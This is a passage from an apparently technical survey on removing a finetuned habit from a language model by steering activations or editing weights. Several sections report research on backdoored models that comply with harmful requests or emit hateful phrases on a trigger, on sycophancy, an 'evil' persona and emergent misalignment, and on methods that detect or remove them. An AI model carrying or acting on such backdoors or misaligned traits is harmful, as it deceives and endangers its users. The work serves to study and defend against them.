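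Dictionary size also affects the choice. Dictionaries with some 18,000 to 20,000 latents had one or two main latents for the behaviour, while one with about 114,000 had about six related latents, each tied to a different kind of harmful behaviour. A larger dictionary could let the company turn down a narrower part of the habit, but the company might have to find and turn down several latents to remove all of it.

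### Latents with several meanings

A latent's label can leave out much of what the latent responds to. Joshi and colleagues describe one GPT-2 SAE latent that fires on fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks. They name such mixed latents as a main reason SAEs did worse than simpler methods in earlier steering comparisons, including the AxBench benchmark. If the company's submarine latent also fires on pipes and pressure valves, turning it down could worsen answers about the company's products.

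Joshi and colleagues select latents by subtracting their average activation on general text from their average activation on text about the topic. This filters out latents that are active everywhere, but in the company's case it would favour latents that represent submarines as a subject. Turning those down could remove submarines from answers to questions about them without stopping the model from mentioning them in recipes. The method is designed to add topics, and Joshi and colleagues note that topic steering has not been shown to steer models reliably away from a topic.

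Their other main result is that scaling the steering strength in proportion to the average strength of active latents achieved 93% to 99% of the gain that a full search found. This average was about 160 times as high in one Gemma 3 SAE as in the GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs, so a steering strength that worked on the small models had no visible effect on Gemma. The company could use this scaling to avoid some trial runs, but it would still have to check how submarine mentions respond to subtraction.

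### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every candidate latent on a full set of prompts takes a lot of compute, so Duan investigated whether measurements that need less compute can predict a latent's side effects. The study covered 300 latents in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each latent's direction at the last token of a range of texts and measured its "stability" and "collateral". Stability is how consistently the latent shifts the next-token scores the same way across texts. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores.

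For small pushes, this should be predictable because adding αd to the activation changes a later latent j by about α(wⱼ·d), where wⱼ is the latent's gradient with respect to the activation. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will therefore disturb many latents. Duan's predictors include how close a latent's direction is to those of other latents, which latents fire together with it, and how strongly its direction directly affects the next-token scores.

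These measurements predicted side effects better than how often or how strongly a latent fires did. For the number of later latents disturbed, the rank correlation between prediction and result ranged from 0.38 in Gemma 2 to 0.63 in Llama (1 would be a perfect ranking). The best single predictor was crowding by neighbouring directions in GPT-2, but the direct effect on next-token scores in Llama.

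Duan then used the predictions to choose held-out latents and steered with them on new texts. In Llama, the latents predicted to do best had 26% less collateral than those predicted to do worst (0.209 against 0.281), but they were not significantly more stable. In GPT-2 they were better on both measures, and in Pythia only on stability. In Gemma they had only slightly less collateral. With a larger dictionary for Llama, the benefit of choosing latents this way was less consistent.

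The company could use such predictions to decide which of several submarine latents to test first. Subtracting a small multiple of a direction should disturb about the same latents as adding it, so the ranking may carry over to suppression. However, Duan tested only addition, and only on models without special finetuning. The measure counts disturbed latents, not changes in behaviour. The assistant could still need a low-collateral latent to state a product fact, and the company would find this out only by asking it about the products.

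## Subtracting a direction from the weights

A weight edit changes the model once, so the edited model runs without any extra code. The simplest edit scales down the whole weight difference:

W = W_base + (1 − λ)ΔW

Setting λ to 0 gives the finetuned model, and 1 gives the base model. If the company finetuned with LoRA, it only has to multiply the update BA by 1 − λ.

Scaling weakens everything the assistant learned in finetuning, not just the habit of mentioning submarines. If every behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, then with the figures from the first section and λ = 0.9, the assistant would mention submarines in 9.8% of everyday answers instead of 80%. But the share of formal answers would also fall from 90% to 36%, and accuracy on product questions from 85% to 17.5%. Attenuation would be 90% and retention 10%, and the two would add up to 100% for any λ.

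Real behaviours change less evenly. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used LoRAs, other weight edits and steering vectors to give Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B various concepts and traits, then varied each intervention's multiplier. It compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. The logarithm of their ratio rose almost linearly for small multipliers, then levelled off. If a finetuned model is on the flat part of this curve, scaling back does little at first, and different behaviours may start to fall at different values of λ. A middle value could therefore weaken the submarines more than the style, but only by chance. Scaling takes almost no compute, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate edits.

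### Task vectors

To be selective, the company needs a weight direction for the habit alone. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, finetuned a model on a single task and subtracted the original weights from the finetuned ones. They called the difference a task vector, τ, and added multiples of it to a model's weights θ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

A negative λ should make the model worse at the task. To test this on an unwanted behaviour, they finetuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%, and then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The table compares the result with other interventions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

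| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Finetuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction also worked on image classifiers. In the largest of three CLIP models, it lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%.

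Ilharco and colleagues started from the original model and pushed a behaviour below its normal level. The company instead wants to remove one behaviour from a model that learned several. It could finetune a fresh copy of the base model on answers with out-of-place submarines, then subtract that copy's task vector from the assistant's weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors of different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, except for similar tasks such as recognising digits in different kinds of images. This might suggest that subtracting one vector would leave the other finetuned behaviours unchanged.

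### Removing one skill out of ten

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, using a model that had learned to control a simulated robot in ten tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, they had a copy finetuned on that task alone. They subtracted one copy's task vector from the ten-task model, then measured the model's success on all ten tasks.

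At full strength (λ = −1), the results varied widely by skill. For five skills, success on the target task fell to 15% or less, while the other nine skills kept an average of 57.8% of their earlier success rate. Subtraction failed to remove three skills, two of which still succeeded every time. For the last two, it removed the target skill, but all the others collapsed too.

The researchers then chose the best strength for each of the five removable skills and tested it from new starting positions. The target skills failed in every trial, but the other skills kept only 52% of their success on average, ranging from 78% down to 4% depending on the skill removed. In four of the five cases, at least one other skill's success fell to zero.

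Subtracting less of the drawer vector preserved more of the other skills. At 0.75 times the vector, the average success rate on three other skills was about 75%, compared with 38% at full strength, and both settings removed the target skill completely. At 1.5 times, every skill failed. Subtracting two skill vectors together reduced success on the skills meant to survive to 10%, and subtracting three or more left the model unable to perform any skill.

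The average cosine between task vectors did not explain which skills survived, so the company can't rely on nearly perpendicular vectors to protect its product facts. Robot control may be an unusually hard test, because a small error early in a movement can ruin the rest of it. Still, the experiment measured retention of several finetuned skills, which the tests on GPT-2 and CLIP did not.

How the tasks relate to each other also matters. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images. They combined the task vector for one dataset with a multiple of the vector for another, and looked for the multiple that best preserved accuracy on the first while lowering it on the second. The two datasets were "aligned" if colour indicated the answer in the same way in both, "contradictory"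 if it indicated opposite answers, and "irrelevant" if it was informative in only one.

| Relation between datasets | Best multiple | Accuracy to keep | Accuracy to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

With irrelevant datasets, subtraction reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to chance and barely affected the other task. With aligned datasets, no subtraction did better than leaving the model unchanged. Li and colleagues also proved that subtraction can remove irrelevant and contradictory tasks under certain conditions, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer. The submarine habit and the formal style are probably mostly unrelated. But if the company sells diving equipment, the habit and the product facts could be aligned, and removing one might damage the other.

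Even unrelated finetuning runs can change a model's weights in partly the same way. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) argues that such a shared component is why ordinary task vectors failed to reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B without harming reasoning and general knowledge.

### Contrastive weight steering

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger's contrastive weight steering is designed to cancel the shared component. For a trait such as sycophancy, it works as follows:

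1. Ask a model a set of simple questions under a system prompt that demands the trait, and again under one that demands its opposite.
2. Remove the system prompts from both sets of answers.
3. Finetune one copy of the model on the answers with the trait, giving weights θ₊, and another on the opposite answers, giving θ₋.
4. Subtract the weights to get the direction w = θ₊ − θ₋.
5. Subtract a multiple of w from the model that needs correcting, which can be the original model or one finetuned from it.

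Both copies learn from answers to the same questions, so they should pick up many of the same things, such as the format and usual length of the answers. Call this shared weight change s and the change for the trait b. If the opposite behaviour produces exactly the opposite change, the two weight differences are s + b and s − b, and

w = (s + b) − (s − b) = 2b

The shared part cancels. For example, suppose the first of two weights holds the style and the second the trait, with s = (3, 0) and b = (0, 1). The copies then differ from the original by (3, 1) and (3, −1), so w = (0, 2). If the model to be corrected differs from the original by (4, 1), subtracting half of w gives (4, 0), which removes the trait and keeps the style. Subtracting the first copy's ordinary task vector instead gives (1, 0), which removes the trait but also three quarters of the style change.

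In practice, the cancellation is only approximate, because the two copies train on different answers and may learn slightly different styles. Any difference in style remains in w.

### When the behaviour has no opposite

Honesty is a natural opposite of flattery, but a habit of mentioning submarines has no obvious opposite. The company could use ordinary answers that simply don't mention them. Since the base model rarely does so anyway, the second copy would learn only the shared part, s, and the difference would be

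w = (s + b) − s = b

This still cancels the shared part, but w is half as long as before, so the company would have to subtract twice as large a multiple to have the same effect on the habit. That would also double any random differences between the two training runs, making the edit noisier.

Training the second copy to avoid submarines even when a user asks about them would be riskier. This copy would learn s + a, where a is the change that produces avoidance, so w would be b − a. Subtracting w from the assistant would add a, making the assistant avoid submarines.

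To prevent this, the company could include the same good answers to questions about submarines in both training sets. The sets would then differ only in whether they bring up submarines in answers to everyday questions. This should cancel much of the weight change from learning to discuss submarines at all, and leave the change from learning to bring them up when they aren't relevant. Vetter and colleagues similarly compared models finetuned on harmful advice with models finetuned on good advice in the same field.

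### Weight steering against activation steering

Fierro and Roger compared contrastive weight steering with persona vectors, the difference-of-means vectors from the section on activations. They derived both from the same narrow questions and tested them on quite different questions. On sycophancy, weight steering generalised better, especially in changing an answer's content as well as its tone.

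One of their experiments closely matches the company's problem, because the sycophancy came from finetuning. They finetuned a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer. In the test problems, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model that had learned to agree with the user would answer incorrectly. Weight steering again counteracted the sycophancy better than activation steering.

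Another experiment tried to restore refusals in a model that had learned never to refuse from finetuning on the GSM8K maths problems. Fierro and Roger derived a refusal direction from blatantly harmful requests and tested it on harmful requests worded like maths problems. Weight steering worked, while activation steering based on the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the finetuning data also generalised surprisingly far, so a company that can repeat its finetuning may not need either method.

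They also steered models towards an "evil" persona and asked them multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. Activation steering generalized less well to these questions when the models answered directly. When the models reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, but activation steering led to more final answers that contradicted the reasoning.

The direction w can also help to diagnose a finetuned model. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine between "evil" weight directions and the weight differences of various finetuned models. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished the models with emergent misalignment from the controls, without anyone needing to find a prompt that brought out bad behaviour. The company could check whether its submarine direction has a clearly higher cosine with the assistant's ΔW than with the weight difference of an unrelated model.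 If it doesn't, finetuning may have used a different direction.

Fierro and Roger tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that broader tests of ability are needed. Perin and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They compared activation steering with several weight edits on the prompted traits from the section on activations. They computed one of these edits with their own method, which requires no finetuning.

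Activation steering left Qwen 2.5 with a score of 12.8 out of 100 for the "evil" trait. Perin and colleagues' method lowered the score to about 5 or less, and contrastive weight steering did at least as well. But contrastive weight steering reduced accuracy on GSM8K to as little as 0.30% in one setting. Perin and colleagues' method kept GSM8K accuracy within one percentage point of the original in five of six settings and lowered it by 5.91 points in the sixth.

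Contrastive weight steering might have removed most of the trait with much less damage if the subtraction had been weaker. The researchers took each method's settings from an experiment on adding traits and only reversed the sign.

The advantage over activation steering may also come partly from the fact that weight steering's direction was learned through finetuning, while the persona vectors were averages of activations. Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on concepts from AxBench and scored the answers from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction-following and fluency combined. The table shows their results for ordinary finetuning at a single layer.

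| Intervention | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Other weight edit | 1.45 | 1.13 |

Trained vectors did about as well as the weight edits in Gemma and better in Qwen, and both methods did much better than the difference of means. This experiment added concepts, so the ranking could differ for removing a habit. Still, a fair test of weights against activations should compare directions trained in the same way and separate the effect of editing many layers from the effect of editing weights. Fierro and Roger included controls for this, such as activation steering at all layers and a contrastive edit restricted to the biases, as well as ordinary task vectors.

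### What a fixed vector cannot reproduce

A bias is a constant that a linear layer adds to its output. For an input h, such a layer computes Wh + b, where b is now the bias. Xu and colleagues write both kinds of intervention in one formula:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Adding a fixed steering vector to the output is the same as changing the bias b, so the company could store a constant subtraction permanently in a bias, but not in a weight matrix. Changing W adds m₁ΔWh instead, which is equivalent to adding a fixed vector only where ΔWh is constant.

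Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend the comparison to a whole multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each transformer layer that processes every token position separately. In its basic form, an MLP computes W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each number. For small changes, the output changes by approximately

- W₂DW₁Δh if steering changes the input by Δh;
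- W₂D(ΔW₁)h + (ΔW₂)φ(W₁h) if finetuning changes the weights.

D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ. Steering before the MLP can reproduce the first part of the weight change if some Δh satisfies W₁Δh = (ΔW₁)h. Steering generally has to act after the MLP to reproduce the part with ΔW₂ as well. Either way, the required activation change depends on h, so most of the steering Adila and colleagues study uses a small trained network that calculates a different vector for each activation.

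Even this more flexible steering can't always reproduce the effect of a weight edit. After the MLP, the residual stream contains x + W₂F(x), where x is the residual stream before the MLP and F(x) is the features the MLP has computed. Editing W₂ changes what those features add to the stream without rescaling x. Linear steering after the MLP acts on the sum, so it changes both terms together.

Adila and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional example. Let x be a number on the first axis, and let F(x) be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The base model produces (x + F(x), 0). Suppose the second axis represents submarines, x = 1 represents a conversation about military matters, and x = −1 represents one about cooking. Finetuning adds 1 to the second axis in the military conversation and nothing in the cooking conversation.

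| Change on the second axis | Military (x = 1) | Cooking (x = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit that adds F(x) | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed vector | 1 | 1 |
| Linear steering that adds ½(x + F(x)) | 1 | −½ |

Only the weight edit makes the required change in both conversations. Subtracting that edit later would undo the habit exactly, but subtracting the fixed vector would leave the cooking conversation at −1.

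Conversely, steering can rescale x, which editing W₂ alone can't do. Adila and colleagues show that using both together can produce changes that neither can produce alone. Their comparison of small changes may also not hold for large ones, such as a subtraction strong enough to remove most of a habit.

Fixed vectors trained at every layer can come fairly close to finetuning. Adila and colleagues compared the two methods on six tests of reasoning and mathematics, using four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The vectors' average accuracy was between 1.7 and 4.7 percentage points below that of full finetuning. But on ListOps, which requires working through long nested lists of operations, Qwen 3 4B scored 11.8 points lower with fixed vectors than with full finetuning.

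### Turning a weight edit into a vector

Training vectors separately doesn't show how much of a particular weight edit a fixed vector can replace. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, started from finished LoRAs and calculated the vectors from them. They scaled a LoRA by s and measured how quickly the hidden state h changes as s moves away from zero:

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s × (dh/ds at s = 0)

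Because this slope differs between prompts, they averaged it over many prompts to get one vector per layer. The approximation therefore has error from curvature, which matters more as s grows, and from the variation between prompts that averaging removes. Kunda and colleagues derived upper bounds for both.

They trained LoRAs that made models answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language. They then tested the behaviours separately and in combination, and measured how often each appeared when it was supposed to. The table shows the averages over the three behaviours.

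| Model | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers | LoRAs themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.4% | 76.4% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.7% | 32.6% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 31.8% | 33.7% | 68.5% |

Across the three models, the vectors at one layer averaged 42.6%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary difference-of-means vectors and 78.2% for the LoRAs. Using all layers closed much of the gap in Qwen but not in the other two models, so the number of layers can't fully explain it.

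The loss also depended on the behaviour. In Mistral, the LoRAs produced bullet points 91.2% of the time, and vectors at all layers did so 64.1% of the time. For analogies, the rates were 77.5% and 0.3%. A constant vector may have lost more of the analogies because a good analogy depends on the question, whereas a bullet point looks much the same in every answer, but Kunda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

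These results seem less favourable to fixed vectors than those of Gröger and colleagues, who kept 88% of the gain on traits using only the constant part of a LoRA's change. But Gröger and colleagues took a separate vector from every weight matrix of the finetuned model, where the effects of earlier layers had already built up. Kunda and colleagues calculated theirs from the slope at the unedited model, which misses effects that appear only at full strength.

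The company could train a LoRA for the submarine habit, convert it into vectors, and compare how well subtracting the vectors and subtracting the LoRA remove the habit. If both work equally well, the company can choose whichever does less damage to the style and product facts. If only subtracting the LoRA works, the vectors have probably missed a part of the habit that varies with the conversation.

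## Separating the weight change into parts

Contrastive weight steering needs two extra finetuning runs to find a direction for the habit. The company could instead split the weight difference it already has into parts and scale down only the part responsible for the submarines. But a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, just as 10 is both 3 + 7 and 4 + 6. A method therefore needs a rule for choosing one split, and the resulting parts may not match the behaviours.

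### Singular value decomposition

The most common rule is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one changes:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term works like a rank-1 LoRA that takes the input's component along vᵢ, scales it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The uᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vᵢ. The terms are in decreasing order of σᵢ, and the first is the best rank-1 approximation of ΔW. *W2T* (2026) points out that the SVD of a LoRA depends only on the product BA, not on the particular B and A, up to the signs of the vectors and ties between singular values.

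Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, detected and controlled what finetuning had taught a model without seeing the training data. In every layer, they applied SVD to ΔW for two matrices that write to the residual stream and kept the top 20 output directions uᵢ of each. They then ran the finetuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. The method flags a new conversation if any cosine falls outside its recorded range. In flagged conversations only, it can also project that direction out of the activations for the rest of the answer.

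False alarms become rarer as the method processes more conversations. Among n ordinary conversations, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested detection on nine kinds of Llama 2 7B models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. For eight of the nine, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of conversations with the trigger. For the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary conversations. The method flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

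They tested control on a Zephyr 7B model that other researchers had finetuned to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. If we treat the forgetting as the target behaviour, we can calculate its attenuation. The table shows accuracy before and after the forgetting, and with steering at two levels of sensitivity.

| Test | Before | After | Steered, 0.94% false alarms | Steered, 8.54% false alarms |
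|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 56.2 |
| Computer security | 44.0 | 28.2 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 28.8 | 25.1 | 24.9 | 25.6 |

At the higher sensitivity, attenuation was 77% for biology and 39% for computer security, and general ability hardly changed. At the lower sensitivity, it was only 26% and 20%. Steering mostly failed on a Llama 2 model finetuned on false facts to make it forget Harry Potter, although the method flagged 91% of conversations about the books. In one example, the steered model correctly placed the giant spider Aragog in the Harry Potter series but named R. L. Stine as the author.

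The submarine habit would be harder to detect than a backdoor. The assistant mentions submarines in most everyday answers, so these mentions would fall within the normal range and the method would never flag them. To detect the habit, the company would have to record the ranges on conversations without submarines. These experiments also didn't measure whether any other finetuned behaviour survived the steering, so it's unclear whether the company could keep its formal style and product facts.

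### When two behaviours overlap

SVD can fail to separate two behaviours even when nothing else is in ΔW. Suppose behaviour A responds to the input e₁ = (1, 0) by writing (1, 0), and behaviour B responds to e₂ = (0, 1) by writing (0.8, 0.6). Both effects have size 1, and the weight change has one of them in each column:

ΔW = [1, 0.8; 0, 0.6]

The semicolon separates the two rows. The first singular value is about 1.34. Its output direction, u₁ = (0.95, 0.32), lies exactly halfway between the two effects and has a cosine of 0.95 with each. The matching input direction, v₁ = (0.71, 0.71), is also equally aligned with e₁ and e₂. The table shows what remains after removing either term.

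| | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| Full ΔW | (1, 0), size 1 | (0.8, 0.6), size 1 |
| First term removed | (0.1, −0.3), size 0.32 | (−0.1, 0.3), size 0.32 |
| Second term removed | (0.9, 0.3), size 0.95 | (0.9, 0.3), size 0.95 |

If A is the submarine habit and B is the formal style, removing the first term weakens both to 32% of their original size. The company could get the same reduction without SVD by multiplying all of ΔW by 0.32. Removing the second term hardly weakens either behaviour, but makes their effects identical. A and B stay equal in size whatever multiples of the two terms the company keeps.

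The first SVD direction captures the most change overall, which here is what the two behaviours have in common. SVD directions must also be perpendicular, so they can't match two behaviours whose effects overlap in direction. Even with less overlap, the first term contains equal amounts of both behaviours. If the cosine between the two effects were 0.1 instead of 0.8, removing that term would leave 67% of each. If the effects were exactly perpendicular, the singular values would be equal, and SVD could return the two behaviours or any rotated mixture of them.

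SVD does better when one behaviour is much stronger than the other. If A writes (3, 0) instead of (1, 0), the first direction is almost the same as A's, and removing the first term leaves 5% of A. But it also leaves only 56% of B, because B partly points the same way.

Zhong and Raghunathan found such mixtures in real models. They computed singular directions for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations in which each direction was most extreme. One Llama direction combined Chinese political essays, programming help, Japanese grammar and a question about the First World War. Some directions matched a habit. The descriptions mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen also used emojis more often, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and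 6% for Llama. But a topic can be in the training data without getting its own direction. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples from OLMo's finetuning data, yet none of the descriptions of OLMo's directions mentioned politics.

### Why LoRA components have no fixed meaning

If the company finetuned with LoRA, ΔW already comes as a sum of components, each with one row of A and one column of B. It is tempting to look for the submarines among these components, but the components themselves are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix M with r rows and columns,

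BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The factors BM⁻¹ and MA produce exactly the same model as B and A, but they have different components.

The two-behaviour example shows why this matters. Suppose the LoRA's first component writes (1, 0) on e₁ and its second writes (0.8, 0.6) on e₂, so that each behaviour has its own component. Deleting the first component removes A and leaves B untouched. With M = [1, 1; 0, 1], the same LoRA has these components instead:

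- The first writes (1, 0) on both e₁ and e₂.
- The second writes (−0.2, 0.6) on e₂.

On e₂, the two components now add up to (1, 0) + (−0.2, 0.6) = (0.8, 0.6), as before. Deleting the first component still removes A, but changes B's effect from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.2, 0.6). The finetuning loss is the same for both versions, so it does not favour the one with separate behaviours.

At rank 1, M is a single number, so the two directions are fixed apart from their scale and sign. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 LoRA on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It achieved 73% to 90% of full finetuning's improvement on three reasoning benchmarks. However, a language model judged only 22% of the LoRA's 448 components to have one clear meaning. When Ward and colleagues trained an SAE on the activations of all the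 components together, 62% of the SAE's latents were judged to have one. Steering with the LoRA's directions gave inconclusive results. Visible effects required more than 50 times the normal activation, and at that strength the model constantly interrupted its reasoning with "Wait".

### Training a LoRA with separate components

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, changed LoRA so that its components are no longer arbitrary. For an input x, TopKLoRA replaces the negative entries of Ax with zero and keeps only the k largest before multiplying by B:

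z = TopK(ReLU(Ax))

change in output = Bz (times a constant)

Mixing the components with a matrix M would change which entries are negative and which are largest, so it would no longer give the same model. The only changes that keep the model the same are reordering the components and rescaling them all together.

Each component, which Masiak and colleagues call a latent, is a conditional steering vector. Latent i adds (aᵢ·x)bᵢ to the output if aᵢ·x is positive and among the k largest values, and adds nothing otherwise. TopKLoRA latents resemble SAE latents, but they are trained to lower the finetuning loss instead of reconstructing activations, so there is no reconstruction error.

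Masiak and colleagues tested the method on models that learned two things at once. The training data had 10,000 ordinary instructions with good answers, and 500 copies of these instructions in which a trigger tag preceded the prompt and the answer was a hateful phrase repeated ten times. The backdoor is the target behaviour, and following instructions is the behaviour to keep. To find the latents behind the backdoor, the researchers ranked all latents by how much they contributed to the difference between prompts with the trigger tag and the same prompts with a harmless one. They then took more and more latents from the top of the ranking until the set passed two tests:

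1. With these latents set to zero, the backdoor never appears.
2. With all other latents set to zero, the backdoor appears about as often as in the full model.

They call such a set a circuit. In every model, setting the circuit to zero removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts containing the trigger. The table compares TopKLoRA with ordinary LoRAs of the same rank, using medians over five training runs. Retention here refers to the improvement in instruction-following.

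| Model and layers adapted | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Retention, ordinary LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89% | 22% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 32% | 103% |
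| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 104% | 102% |

With nine adapted layers, TopKLoRA clearly separated the two behaviours, while the ordinary LoRA did not. With one adapted layer, neither method worked well in these two small models, although TopKLoRA worked well in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. With all layers adapted, ordinary LoRAs also had high median retention, but retention fell to 21% in one Gemma run.

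TopKLoRA also does better on the random control from the first section. In Gemma with nine adapted layers, removing a random set of TopKLoRA latents as large as the circuit left the median backdoor rate at 100%. The same test on the ordinary LoRA brought the rate to zero, because the random set contained more than two thirds of the LoRA. The ordinary LoRA's "circuit" was therefore hardly more specific to the backdoor than any other large part of that LoRA.

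The second test is stricter than the company needs. To weaken a habit, the company only has to remove enough latents to stop it, even if those latents can't reproduce the habit alone. Removing the top 1.2% to 6.8% of the TopKLoRA latents was enough to stop the backdoor, compared with 20.6% to 38.9% for ordinary LoRAs. Removing this smaller set should also do less damage to other behaviours.

Masiak and colleagues checked the search on Gemma models in which they knew where the backdoor was, because they had let the backdoor examples update only the first few latents of each adapted matrix. With eight such latents out of 64, a median of 98% of the circuit lay among them, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With only two, the share fell to 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance. In every model, some subset of the planted latents could produce the backdoor alone, but the full set did so in only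 two of eleven models, so some planted latents apparently suppress the backdoor. Several different sets of latents can therefore produce the same behaviour, and a search may find any of them.

The company would have to choose TopKLoRA before finetuning, so the method can't help with an assistant that already has the habit. The search relies on pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger, and a habit that appears whatever the user asks has no such pairs. The company could perhaps rank latents by comparing answers with and without submarines instead, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did with SAE latents. Producing a fixed phrase after a fixed tag is also simpler than working submarines into a pasta recipe.

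### Splitting the training gradients

ΔW is the sum of many small updates, and the updates may be easier to separate than their sum. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, decomposed the gradients of individual training examples. The gradient of an example is a vector with one entry for each trainable weight, and it shows how the weights would have to change to affect the model's loss on that example. The method has four steps:

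1. Compute the gradient of every training example.
2. Compress the gradients and rescale them so that a step of the same size changes the loss by about the same amount in any direction.
3. Learn a dictionary of directions, called atoms, such that each gradient is approximately a sum of a few atoms.
4. Convert an atom back into a weight direction v and add or subtract a multiple of it.

The third step resembles an SAE, except that it decomposes gradients instead of activations. Unlike singular vectors, atoms don't have to be perpendicular, so they could in principle match two behaviours whose directions overlap.

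Rosser finetuned Gemma 3 4B on 5,000 mixed instructions with a rank-8 LoRA and learned 500 atoms. He steered with five of them, using five strengths in both directions, and counted how often the matching behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions. The table shows the highest and lowest rates.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 58% | 59% | 8% |
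| Answers starting with yes or no | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 50% | 55% | 0% |

Four of the five behaviours nearly or completely disappeared at some setting. Rosser measured each behaviour with a simple text pattern and did not test whether the model kept its other abilities. When he suppressed requests for missing input, the model answered incomplete instructions with "Okay." At high strengths, the atom for yes-or-no answers made the text incoherent.

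There may also be no atom for submarines. Rosser found that the atoms grouped examples by type of task, such as arithmetic or grammar correction, and not by topic. Only 43 of the 500 atoms had examples with an average gradient cosine above 0.1, and most of the others were noise or broad mixtures. However, an atom with a low cosine could still have a strong effect, as the one for bulleted lists did with a cosine of just 0.103.

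Formal style and submarines would also have to vary separately in the company's training data. If every formal example mentions submarines, one atom can represent both, but the method has a chance of giving them separate atoms if some formal examples don't. Diff Mining has the same limitation with output tokens.

### Learning which rows to keep

A further option is to search ΔW directly for the rows that carry a behaviour. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each row of ΔW a multiplier αᵢ between 0 and 1:

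W = W_base + α ⊙ ΔW

The operation ⊙ multiplies each row of ΔW by its own αᵢ. Setting αᵢ = 0 returns a row to its base-model weights, and setting αᵢ = 1 keeps its finetuned weights.

The method learns a score sᵢ for every row. At each training step, it draws a random budget k and sets

αᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c)

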